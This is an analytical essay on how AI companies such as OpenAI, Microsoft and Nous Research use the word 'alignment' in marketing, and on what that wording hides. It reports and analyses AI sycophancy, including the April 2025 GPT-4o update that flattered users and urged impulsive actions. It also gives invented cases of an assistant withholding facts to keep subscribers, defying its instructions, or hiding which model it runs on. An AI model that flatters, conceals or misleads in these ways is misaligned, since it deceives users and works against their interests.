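# How AI companies use the word "alignment" in consumer marketing, and what it obscures

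## What can "aligned" mean when a company says it of a product?

AI alignment is research on getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. The companies that sell AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, employ many of these researchers and have brought the word into their marketing. A company may say that its assistant's goals are aligned with the user's, that its business model aligns its incentives with the user's, or that a new model (the trained software underneath the assistant) is its "most aligned" so far. These claims are about a product, a firm's finances and a piece of software, so evidence for one may be no evidence for the others. Customers who hear the same word each time have little reason to suspect this.

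### Trying to do what someone wants

Many researchers start from a definition by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called an AI aligned, or more exactly "intent aligned", when it "is trying to do what you want". The stereotypical failure is a system whose goal conflicts with humanity's, such as making a great many paperclips when people want to flourish.

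The important word in Christiano's definition is "trying". Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. Christiano would call this assistant aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Better information would make it more useful, but not more aligned. Good behaviour alone doesn't show that a system is aligned, since it might give the right answers only while someone is watching. Technical alignment therefore means that a model pursues the goals its makers intended, including when nobody is checking.

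Christiano's definition is deliberately narrow. It leaves aside which goals are good, and it works for any operator, whether a user, a company or a government. Other writers use "alignment" more broadly to mean the agreement of AI systems with human values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that this common description is incomplete unless it specifies whose values count, how closely the system must match them, and by what standard. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, complain that the word suggests bringing two well-defined things into line. People's goals, interests, stated preferences and the preferences their behaviour reveals can all differ. Someone may say they want to put the phone down at ten, then scroll until one even though they need the sleep. An assistant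 could "align" with the stated wish or with the scrolling, and a company could describe either as giving people what they want.

### How a preference becomes a score

Developers have no way to write "what people want" directly into a model, so they estimate it. The usual method is preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate more highly. In outline it goes like this:

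1. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects a great many such choices.
2. The developer fits a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a number. In the standard formula the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.
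3. The developer then adjusts the assistant, over many rounds, so that its answers earn higher scores.

The second step produces a forecast of a rater's choice. It doesn't measure whether the person who followed the advice ended up better off. The rater usually sees the answer but not its results, and often isn't the person with the problem. A warm, confident, agreeable answer can win the comparison against one that is right but unwelcome. The score is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer cares about, and its flaws matter more the more strongly training optimizes for it. The known flaw here is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, cites research that found sycophancy to be a systematic feature of assistants trained on human feedback.

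Preference training can still be useful, since raters often do prefer the answer that helps. But "alignment" evokes moral harmony, as LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) observe in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, while developers typically implement it through narrow proxies such as these. Whether anyone exploits that considerable gap is a separate question. The choice of proxy can also reflect the company's interests. Lange argues that a developer faces a conflict of loyalty when engagement, retention or satisfaction figures shape how it tunes an assistant, because the same change may benefit the business and do nothing for the user.

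### The older, economic sense

Economists were talking about aligned incentives long before anyone talked about aligned models. In their standard case, a principal delegates a task to an agent who has interests of their own. For example, if a homeowner pays an estate agent a 2% commission, holding out for an extra $10,000 would bring the owner $9,800 and the agent $200, so the agent has good reason to recommend a quick sale. A contract that paid the agent a higher commission on the last few thousand dollars would align their incentives better.

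*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects the two literatures. It traces the AI problem to a gap between the reward a designer specifies and what the relevant people value. It treats this as a close analogue of the principal-agent problem, since a reward function, like a contract, leaves things out.

LaCroix stresses that the economic problem depends on information as well as pay. The principal may be unable to observe what the agent does, judge the agent's abilities beforehand, or prove to a court what happened. With full information on both sides, a principal could in theory write a contract that gets good service from an agent with quite different goals. Without it, even an agent with identical incentives can act against the principal's wishes by mistake. So in the human case, conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for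 the agent to serve the principal badly. A company that says it does well only when its users do well could be telling the truth and still serve them badly, because it cannot see whether they are better off and goes by how often they come back.

An AI assistant involves two layers of delegation, because the user relies on the company and the company relies on the model. Incentive alignment is about whether the company earns more when its users are better off. Technical alignment is about the model. User alignment is about whether the product, as the user encounters it, acts in the user's interests, and it can fail because of either the company or the model.

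### Whom the assistant works for

In what follows, a principal is a party on whose behalf an assistant acts. Principals include the user, a business that has built the assistant into its own shop or app, and the developer that trained the model and can retrain it. Advertisers and the wider public also have a stake in the assistant's answers, but it doesn't ordinarily act on their behalf.

These interests can all conflict. A shop wants to make a sale, while its customer wants the cheapest adequate kettle. An advertiser wants a mention that the user would rather not see, and a user may want help with something that harms a neighbour. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties (the AI agent, the user, the developer and society) and counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. One example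 is a system that favours the developer by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. On this account, though, a system that favours the user at the developer's expense might be aligned in the ethical sense and merely not commercially viable. That seems right as ethics, but a company has to worry about commercial viability, so it is under most pressure to correct this sort of alignment.

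AI companies have to rank the parties whose instructions their models follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, does so openly. The October 2025 version puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then OpenAI's adjustable instructions, then the instructions of the deploying business (which OpenAI calls the "developer"), then the user's, and finally a set of defaults. Advertisers have no rank of their own, so their wishes would carry authority only if OpenAI or the deploying business passed them on as instructions.

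In several of the worked examples in the *Model Spec*, the business's interests conflict with the user's. A shop called Acme tells the assistant to steer customers towards Acme's products, and when a customer asks for a competitor's product, the approved reply declines and offers a similar one from Acme. Another business tells its bot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks outright, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot. OpenAI adds that a business that uses its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies, but a model that gives the approved reply has done what OpenAI wanted and left the user misinformed.

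Obeying the business doesn't always mean failing the user. In another example, a maths tutor has instructions not to give out solutions, a 14- or 15-year-old demands one, and the approved reply gives a hint, which probably serves the student better.

In its document on model behaviour, OpenAI says it allows businesses so much latitude because it trusts that those which impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive in an open market. This argument has some force in the Acme case, where the customer can see the refusal and shop elsewhere. It has much less in Fred's case, because customers who don't know something is being concealed can't shop elsewhere in response.

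### Whether to cancel a $20 plan

An invented case shows how the three senses differ. A user pays $20 a month for an assistant and asks it whether to cancel. For months the user has used it for little besides polishing emails, which the free plan would cover. Suppose the paid extras are worth $5 a month to this person. Cancelling would leave the user $15 a month better off, and the company would lose $20 a month in revenue, minus any savings on running costs.

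Suppose the company has told the model to keep subscribers. When a user considers cancelling, the model lists the features they would lose but doesn't mention that the free plan would meet their needs, and the user stays. This is an engineering success, because the model pursued the goal its maker gave it and would have done so unobserved. But the user is paying for a plan they don't need, and the company profits from that.

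Now suppose the company has instructed the model to base its advice only on the user's needs, and the model recommends cancelling. The model and the product both do what they should, but the company loses revenue if the user cancels.

The model could also recommend cancelling even though it was instructed to retain the customer. The user would benefit just as much, but a safety researcher would have good reason to be alarmed, because a model that ignores its instructions whenever it thinks that's best will sometimes be wrong.

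In the last variation, the user is writing a dissertation with the assistant's help, and the extras are now worth $60 a month. The company and the user both benefit if the user stays, and the model has instructions to advise honestly. But preference training has left the model inclined to agree with people, so when the user mentions feeling rather pleased at the thought of cancelling, it congratulates them on a sensible decision. The user loses $40 a month in net value and the company loses a subscriber, even though nobody's incentives were at fault.

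| What happens | Technical alignment | User alignment | Incentive alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model follows an order to retain; user overpays | Yes | No | No |
| Model follows an order to advise honestly; user cancels and saves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model defies an order to retain; user cancels and saves | No | Yes | No |
| Model flatters a user who would gain by staying; user cancels | No | No | Yes |

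None of the three columns implies another, because for any two of them, some row has a "yes" in the first and a "no" in the second, and another has the reverse. Honest advice may earn trust that brings customers back, so a company might object that the second row is unfair to it. But that is a prediction about revenue over several years, and a single honest conversation is not evidence for it.

OpenAI has a written rule close to this case. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section headed "No other objectives" to the *Model Spec* in September 2025. It says the assistant must not adopt, as a goal of its own, revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other language model providers. The example is about joining rather than leaving. A free-plan user who is short of money and needs quick coding hints and help with emails wonders about upgrading. The approved answer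 compares the plans and suggests that the free one may well be enough. The assistant may still recommend a paid plan where it is the best fit. No later instruction can override the rule, because it is one of the fixed rules at the top of the ranking. On paper, it rules out what the first row of the table describes for ChatGPT's own subscription. It does not cover a gym that builds an assistant on the same model and wants to keep its members.

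OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the section as a commitment about the company's intention to optimise answers for user benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The post acknowledges that production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Training can teach behaviour that contradicts it, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations. Such a rule therefore states the company's aim, and whether a given model follows it is a question of technical alignment that has to be tested.

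The post also notes that the *Model Spec* describes the model, not the entire product. People at a company decide the renewal price, the discount that appears when someone reaches the cancellation page, and the number of clicks it takes to leave, and they make these decisions outside the model. As Lange argues, aligning an assistant's behaviour with a user's interests at a particular moment is different from aligning the developer's choices with what it owes that user, and the developer can keep revising the system after the user has come to depend on it. OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* at least three times since it added the revenue rule, most recently in August 2026. Its published summaries of those revisions mention no change to the rule, but the company can still change it.

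## Where do AI companies make the claim, and in what words?

OpenAI's post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) contains the most direct version of the claim, addressed to ChatGPT users: "Our goals are aligned with yours." OpenAI's stated reason, in the next sentence, is that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long haul.

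This is a claim of incentive alignment, though it looks like a promise of user alignment, because the goals in question are the company's and the reason given is about revenue. OpenAI expects people to subscribe if ChatGPT helps them, but a subscription doesn't show that it has. People might also subscribe because ChatGPT pleases them, or stay subscribed because they never got round to cancelling. The more such customers there are, the weaker the link between the company's income and its users' welfare.

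OpenAI also said it judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for, though it did not explain how it finds that out. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are still a measure of engagement, even if a better one than minutes on the screen.

Much of the post describes times ChatGPT served people badly. An update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it. GPT-4o had also sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI's remedies included a reminder to take a break during long sessions. The sample reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which mentions a break. OpenAI had also worked with more than 90 physicians to write grading criteria for difficult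 conversations. Such criteria can measure whether a model responds well to someone in distress, but not whether the company's goals match its customers'.

In the post, OpenAI says it holds itself to "one test", which is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This may be a good question for a team to ask itself, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the answer.

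The 2025 argument also dates from a time when OpenAI could make it about subscriptions alone, and it doesn't cover money from advertisers. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was expanding its advertising business inside ChatGPT.

### Needs of users, needs of developers

OpenAI opens its *Model Spec* by saying it wants its models to be useful, safe and "aligned with the needs of users and developers", where developers are the businesses that deploy the models. It later notes, in defining a user, that users' goals "may not align with the developer's goals". When the two conflict, no model can be fully aligned with both, and OpenAI's ranking of instructions generally puts the business first. OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the things it must do to realise its vision, though such protection is not obviously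 a need of either group.

The word has several other uses in the same document. "Misaligned goals" is OpenAI's name for the risk that an assistant pursues the wrong objective, for example by deleting every file when someone asks it to clean up their desktop. An instruction is "misaligned" when it conflicts with one of higher rank. A model's hidden reasoning may include "unaligned content", such as thoughts about answers that would break OpenAI's policies. Each use is clear enough in context, but a customer who reads only the opening lines cannot know that "aligned" will later mean obeying a ranking that places customers fairly low.

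When it announced an earlier version of the document, OpenAI used the same phrase and published early results on how well its models followed the document's principles. Those results are evidence about technical alignment because they compare what a model does with what its maker wrote. Fred, the bot that hides which model it runs on, would pass that comparison, so the results cannot show that following the document meets a customer's needs.

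### How the wording developed

OpenAI was more careful in the first months of ChatGPT. In February 2023, after users had complained of biased and offensive answers, it published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, which called better methods for "aligning AI systems with human values" a top priority. OpenAI distinguished its own intent, a safe and useful tool, from the user's intent, a helpful answer to a particular request, and acknowledged that training sometimes fell short of both. It planned to let people customise ChatGPT, but warned that taking this to the extreme risked producing "sycophantic AIs" that amplify what people already believe.

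OpenAI's 2023 post describes alignment as unfinished research on models, while its 2025 post describes it as an existing fact about the company. The two claims don't contradict each other because they have different subjects, but a reader who learned the word from the first post could easily misread the second as news that the research had succeeded.

AI companies have promised alignment with the individual customer since at least May 2023, when Inflection was launching a chatbot named Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, who had started Inflection after co-founding the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued in *Why create personal AI?* (2023) that companies paid to show advertisements have an inherent incentive to show the most engaging content, whatever its quality or effect on society. Inflection's mission, by contrast, was to "firmly align your AI with you, and your interests, above all else". Suleyman wrote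 that such goals were hard even to define and that significant progress might take years.

His essay promised to put people first both in the product and in "the way we get paid", which combines user alignment with incentive alignment. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he thought it important that users pay, so that the company's interests would be aligned with theirs. Pi was free at the time and Inflection would only "probably" charge for it later, so the claim rested on a business model the company had not yet adopted.

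By October 2024 Suleyman was chief executive of Microsoft AI. In Microsoft's *An AI companion for everyone* (2024), he promised that its relaunched consumer assistant, Copilot, would be "in your corner, by your side and always strongly aligned with your interests". The sentence also appears as a pull quote on Microsoft AI's site. Seventeen months earlier he had said that many big technology companies struggle to put users first because they prioritise advertisers and content creators. He was now making much the same promise on behalf of a big technology company, this time without giving a financial reason to believe it.

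Suleyman was probably describing an ambition when he wrote "always strongly aligned", since the same post called the product only the first careful steps of a journey that would take years. Microsoft was more exact further down the page, where its Copilot team promised that Copilot Vision, a feature that looks at the web page a user is viewing, would neither store that content nor use it for training, and that Microsoft would permanently discard the data at the end of each session. An auditor with access to Microsoft's systems could check those promises but would hardly know how to begin checking "always strongly aligned".

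### Models sold as "aligned to you"

Nous Research, which makes open models that anyone can download and run, uses the word more freely than the larger companies do. When it launched Hermes 3 in 2024, it complained that many other models refuse simple questions or invent "an authority's form of morality". It set out instead to make AIs that "seamlessly align to individuals and their needs and wants". A person's needs and wants can differ, as when someone needs sleep but wants to keep scrolling at one in the morning.

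Nous Research released its next model, Hermes 4, in August 2025. *Hermes 4 14B*, the download page for one of the smaller versions, gives the company's mission as "Frontier Capabilities Aligned to You". The page showed about 196,000 downloads in a month. Product Hunt, a site where companies present new software to enthusiasts, lists Hermes 4 on its *Nous Research* page with the tagline "Powerful reasoning model that's aligned to you".

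Unusually, Nous Research also named a test, a benchmark it built called RefusalBench, which measures how willing a model is to help where other models commonly decline. The company says Hermes 4 had the best score of any popular model, open or closed. The score supports a claim that Hermes 4 refuses less, but it is much weaker support for "aligned to you". A refusal can fail a user, such as a nurse who needs to know a lethal dose, but it can also protect a user. Buyers also can't tell from a low refusal rate whether the model will flatter them or give good advice.

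Nous Research's own phrases suggest that it means something narrower. In a launch note, it called its models both "user-aligned" and "neutrally aligned". The two terms are consistent if the company tried to leave out its own values so that customers could supply theirs. The download page likewise describes models "being able to be aligned to your values", which leaves the aligning to the customer. These phrases promise a model that obeys the user, or at least one the user can adjust. Some users want that, but following a person's instructions is different from acting in their interests.

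### The claims side by side

| Date | Company | Audience | Exact words | Sense | Test named beside the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Feb 2023 | OpenAI | ChatGPT's users and critics | "aligning AI systems with human values" | Technical, extended to human values | None |
| 2 May 2023 | Inflection, through Suleyman | General readers | "firmly align your AI with you, and your interests, above all else" | User | None |
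| 3 May 2023 | Inflection, through Fortune | Business readers | "aligned with those of its customers" (Fortune's paraphrase) | Incentive | None |
| 2024 | Nous Research | People who download open models | "seamlessly align to individuals and their needs and wants" | User, mixed with obedience | None |
| 1 Oct 2024 | Microsoft | Consumers | "always strongly aligned with your interests" | User | None |
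| 4 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT's users | "Our goals are aligned with yours" | Incentive, in the language of user alignment | Only the staff's own reassurance |
| Aug 2025 | Nous Research | People who download open models | "Frontier Capabilities Aligned to You" | Obedience to the user | RefusalBench |
| 29 Aug 2025 | Nous Research, on Product Hunt | Software enthusiasts | "Powerful reasoning model that's aligned to you" | Obedience to the user | None |
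| 27 Oct 2025 | OpenAI, in the *Model Spec* | Developers, researchers, interested users | "aligned with the needs of users and developers" | User, as an aim, for two groups at once | Adherence results, with an earlier version |
| 2026 | OpenAI, explaining the *Model Spec* | Readers of its blog | "to keep powerful AI aligned with human interests" | Technical, extended to humanity | None |

All ten claims come from four companies, and Suleyman alone made three of them, so the habit is less general than talk of "AI companies" suggests. The claims also differ on whom or what the alignment is with: human values, "you", a firm's customers, users together with developers, or humanity. Only two of the claims come with a measurement. RefusalBench counts refusals and OpenAI's adherence results compare a model with a rulebook, so neither shows whether customers end up better off. Companies also call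 new models their "most aligned" yet, which compares them with earlier models without specifying any benefit to the customer.

### "On your side" and "works for you"

Other companies make similar promises without the word, and some of these are bolder. In November 2025, Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine and a browser assistant, wrote that "Your user agent works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. Amazon had threatened it with legal action, and Perplexity had an obvious interest in defending its assistant's access to a retailer's site. But Perplexity clearly named the user as the assistant's principal and ruled itself out, which neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has done. A single hidden instruction to favour Perplexity at a user's expense would prove the claim false. By comparison, a company can be "aligned with" a customer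 and with several other parties at the same time.

Replika, a companion app in which people design a character and talk to it, has used a warmer slogan, "Always on your side", according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The regulator also reports that the character's mood depends on what the user says, how often they get in touch, and how many gifts or coins they give it, which are in-app purchases. A user who has grown fond of the character therefore has a reason to visit and to pay, because both affect how it seems to feel. Whether this harms anyone is an empirical question, but it seems at odds with the slogan.

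Replika's App Store description in 2026 says the app "gently nudges you towards the life you actually want", for instance by suggesting a walk instead of doomscrolling. Bristow and colleagues distinguish between people's considered wishes and the preferences their behaviour reveals. In those terms, Replika claims that it puts considered wishes first. The same description advertises check-ins that arrive when the app is closed. These could get someone out for a walk or back into the app, and the company would have to count how often each happens to support its claim.

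Google, Meta and xAI mostly advertise qualities other than alignment. Google's App Store text describes Gemini as a "personal, proactive and powerful AI assistant" and promises users control by saying that they always approve the work it prepares. xAI recommends its chatbot Grok to people who value "truth-seeking, creativity, and real-time knowledge", and eSafety quotes a similar line about "unfiltered answers". Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the company's Alexandr Wang described it as a big early step towards "personal superintelligence". This is a claim about power, and the word "personal" doesn't specify whose purposes that power will serve. Muse had no advertising at launch, but Wang said that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

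### Does the word reach mass advertising?

AI companies mostly don't use the word "alignment" in their consumer marketing. App store descriptions are a good place to check, because anyone who installs an app on a phone comes across them. OpenAI's 2026 listing for *ChatGPT* offers "Your everyday AI assistant" and mentions recipes, travel itineraries and birthday presents, but not alignment. Anthropic's listing from November 2026 describes Claude as "designed to be reliable, accurate, and collaborative". The word "alignments" appears on that page in a review by a customer who is pleased that the app's text size matches their iPad settings. Google's and Replika's descriptions don't use the word either.

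Copilot allows the closest comparison because Microsoft wrote about the same product for two audiences. Suleyman's post uses three phrases in a row: "in your corner," "by your side," and "aligned with your interests." In the Australian App Store, Microsoft kept the friendlier "in your corner and by your side" and left out the more technical-sounding third phrase. Nobody at the company has explained why. A copywriter may have found "aligned" too stiff for a store listing, or may have been short of space.

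Paid advertising follows the same pattern. At the Super Bowl in February 2026, 15 of the 66 commercials were for AI companies or used AI in their making, according to figures in Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Meta pitched AI as a way to do things people couldn't do before, while Microsoft and others offered relief from work. Google's commercial showed a mother and son trying out designs for their new home, as described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI, Google, Amazon, and Meta Made AI the Star of Super Bowl*. Amazon made a joke of the fear of an AI takeover, with the actor Chris Hemsworth imagining that its assistant Alexa+ was plotting his death. That was about as close as any of the companies came to the subject of alignment research.

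Anthropic came closest to an argument about incentives. Its commercials mocked advertisements inside chatbots and ended with "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". They implied, without mentioning alignment, that a company without advertisers will serve viewers better. The analytics firm PeakMetrics, cited by Marketing Brew, suggested that the campaign resonated less widely than OpenAI's because viewers needed to know about OpenAI's advertising plans. The word "aligned" would have needed even more explanation. Anthropic's billboards in San Francisco the previous May had used simpler language, including "AI that you can trust", according to Fortune (2026).

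OpenAI's other campaigns have kept to everyday life. Search Engine Journal's *The Gap Between AI’s Heartwarming Ads And Its Real Goal* describes commercials in which ordinary people get help with dinner or a fitness routine. MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026) covers a June campaign about vivid images and natural-sounding conversation. *ChatGPT upends the lonely granny cliché in new campaign* (Hall, 2026) describes a July campaign in which three lively older women try ChatGPT's new voice feature. Before the Super Bowl, Andrew Frank of the research firm Gartner told AdExchanger that the general theme was "AI humanism". He thought companies wanted people to see AI as something that helps them connect emotionally, rather than as fake and sloppy.

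An advertisement can convey loyalty without stating it, though. In October 2026 OpenAI released a short film in India called "The Notice", in which a property developer claims a family's ancestral house and the family uses ChatGPT while searching for the deeds. They come to treat it affectionately as one of their own. In a review titled *An ad from an AI company that's entirely human*, Derungs (2026) summed up the story as a family's fight "with ChatGPT quietly on their side", which is a fair description. The film could leave viewers with a strong impression that ChatGPT is aligned with its users, without OpenAI having made a claim that anyone could check.

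The word therefore appears mainly in company blogs, founders' essays, rulebooks and the pages where enthusiasts download models. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and probably only a small fraction have read "Our goals are aligned with yours". The claim still deserves checking, because those who have read it are likely to include journalists, researchers, officials and unusually attentive customers, who help shape what others believe about these companies. But it can't be the main reason most people trust an assistant, and if it were false, it would not follow that OpenAI had misled its customers in general.

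## Does a subscription give the company the same interests as the user?

OpenAI's case for "Our goals are aligned with yours" is based on subscriptions, and it is fairly strong. A flat monthly fee brings in the same amount whether a subscriber uses ChatGPT for ten minutes a day or three hours, and every extra question uses more of the company's computing power. So a company that lives on flat fees, unlike one that sells advertising space, has no direct reason to keep people talking. It needs subscribers to think the service is worth another $20 next month. In the same post, OpenAI observes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that ChatGPT can now book a doctor's appointment or summarise an inbox while its user does something else.

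Customers can also leave an assistant more easily than a social network, where many users stay because their friends are there. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz draws this contrast in *AI Companion Piece* and expects people to have plenty of fairly good rivals to choose from, though he worries that what an assistant has learned about its user could make switching harder. On this view, a company that fools its customers will eventually lose them and some of their friends. If subscribers can tell what is good for them and cancel when they aren't getting it, the company's income should follow their welfare fairly closely.

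Subscribers can cancel if an assistant serves them badly, but they may not be able to tell when it does. People often ask an assistant because they can't judge the matter themselves. A tenant who gets wrong advice about their lease probably can't tell that it's wrong, and may go on believing it and paying for more advice for years.

### Why people come back

OpenAI treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. They often are, but people can also return out of habit or dependence, and OpenAI would count them all as daily users if they opened it every morning. A bookkeeper might benefit by using it to sort invoices, which saves an hour. A commuter might open it out of habit, the way he used to open a news app, and be unable to name anything he got from it last week. A student might be growing dependent on it, asking it to approve every message to her sister before she sends it, which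 she wouldn't have considered doing a year ago.

A user's absence is just as hard to interpret. Someone who learns enough from ChatGPT to write their own spreadsheet formulas may stop asking about them. That is a success by OpenAI's own description of what ChatGPT is for, but it lowers the number of returning users. The newsletter jasmi.news describes "user retention" as another name for psychological dependence.

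OpenAI can't tell these people apart from log-in and billing records, which don't show what happened after the conversation. It would have to find that out, for example by asking them a month later whether they took the advice and how it turned out.

### What two percentage points are worth

Suppose a $20 monthly plan costs the company $8 a month to serve, leaving $12 per customer. If 90% of customers renew each month, the average customer stays for 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 months and yields $120 after those costs.

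Now the company makes its assistant a little more flattering, and renewal rises to 92%. The average stay becomes 1 / (1 − 0.92) = 12.5 months, and the same customer yields $150. In general:

value of a customer = (monthly price − monthly cost) / (1 − renewal rate)

Flattered customers may also chat more, which costs the company money. Flattery breaks even when 12.5 × (20 − cost) = 120, where cost is the monthly cost of serving a customer. That gives $10.40, so flattery increases profit unless it raises the cost by more than 30% from $8. If a message costs two cents, $8 covers 400 messages a month, and a flattered customer could send up to 520 before flattery reduced the company's profit.

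The formula doesn't depend on flattery, though. An assistant that raised renewal to 92% by becoming more useful would also be worth an extra $30 per customer. OpenAI is right that helping people pays, but flattering them can pay just as much, and it may be much easier than making a model cleverer.

A company could also adopt the flattering version without anyone deciding to flatter customers. If it gives each version to 10,000 customers, it can expect about 9,000 renewals with the old version and 9,200 with the flattering one, a difference much too large to be chance. The staff would learn that customers prefer the new version, but not that one customer believed it when it said a quarrel with a brother was all the brother's fault.

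A reputation for flattery can cancel the gain. If obvious flattery makes two more customers in every hundred leave each month, renewal falls back to 90%. A subscription therefore protects customers much better against flattery they notice and dislike than against subtle flattery.

### Flat fees, limits and meters

How the company charges also matters. Suppose again that a message costs two cents to serve, and that a customer goes from sending 400 messages a month to 500. Before the increase, the company's monthly margin on that customer was $12 under each of these plans, which are also invented.

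| Plan | Price | Company's margin after the increase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $20, however many messages | $10 | −$2 |
| Usage limit | $20 for up to 400 messages, $40 for more | $30 | +$18 |
| Metered | 5 cents a message | $15 | +$3 |

The flat fee fits OpenAI's argument best, because extra use costs the company money. But the company profits most from a customer who pays and never uses the product. The flat fee also gives the company a reason to spend less on answers, by making them shorter or sending questions to a cheaper model.

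A usage limit removes much of this protection. Extra messages below the limit still cost the company money, but a customer who is about to reach it may upgrade to a more expensive plan. The company therefore benefits when people need slightly more than their current plan allows.

Under metered billing, the company earns more from every additional message, including those an assistant prompts by ending each answer with an offer to do something else. But customers can see what each use costs, and someone who forgets about the service for six months pays nothing. None of the three arrangements ties the company's revenue to the quality of the advice.

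### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users so openly that OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and giving too little thought to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation and describes the training.

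The score that guides the last stage of ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, is safe, follows the *Model Spec* and is liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model remembers past conversations and used fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

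Made-up scores show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs ratings give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the thumbs ratings count for a tenth of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever they count for more than a third, even though nobody has changed the primary signal or decided that flattery is good.

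OpenAI's checks before the launch had several gaps:

- Its standard tests, on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, generally came out well, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time.
- It ran an A/B test, which means giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing the results with the old one. The users seemed to like it.
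- Expert testers tried the model by hand. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and went with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

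The *Model Spec* already told the model to avoid sycophancy, so flattering everyone was a failure of technical alignment: the model was not pursuing the goals its maker had written down. jasmi.news disagrees that the fault was technical, because OpenAI was able to make the model less obsequious and eventually did. It attributes the problem to conflicts between safety and product goals, and between what people say they want from an AI and the answers they give a thumbs-up. Both explanations seem right, but for different stages. Training produced a model that broke OpenAI's rules, and then people at OpenAI who had been told that something was off released it because its metrics were good.

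### What OpenAI was counting

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company. Four employees said that users in an A/B test preferred the answers from a new version of ChatGPT, known to staff as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy before the launch.

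This case closely resembles the invented example, except that the company counted daily visits rather than renewals. The flattering version brought users back more, and the only evidence against it was that a group of experienced people disliked how it felt.

The reaction to HH supports OpenAI's argument up to a point. The company's most vocal users hated HH and mocked it, and the company withdrew it within days. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it went back to, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further because it would lose gains in maths, science and coding, so a less obvious form of flattery remained in the default model.

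The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI says it is not yet clear how far the chatbot causes such crises and how far these people would have become ill anyway. The cases can't settle this because there is no comparison group. But many of these users returned every day for hours at a time, so it is hard to treat daily use as a sign that a user is well.

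OpenAI still wanted users to keep coming back. In August 2025, it told them that it cared more about whether they got things done than about time spent or clicks. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He wrote to staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can reach such a target by making a better product, but also by flattering users, as the HH version of ChatGPT would have done.

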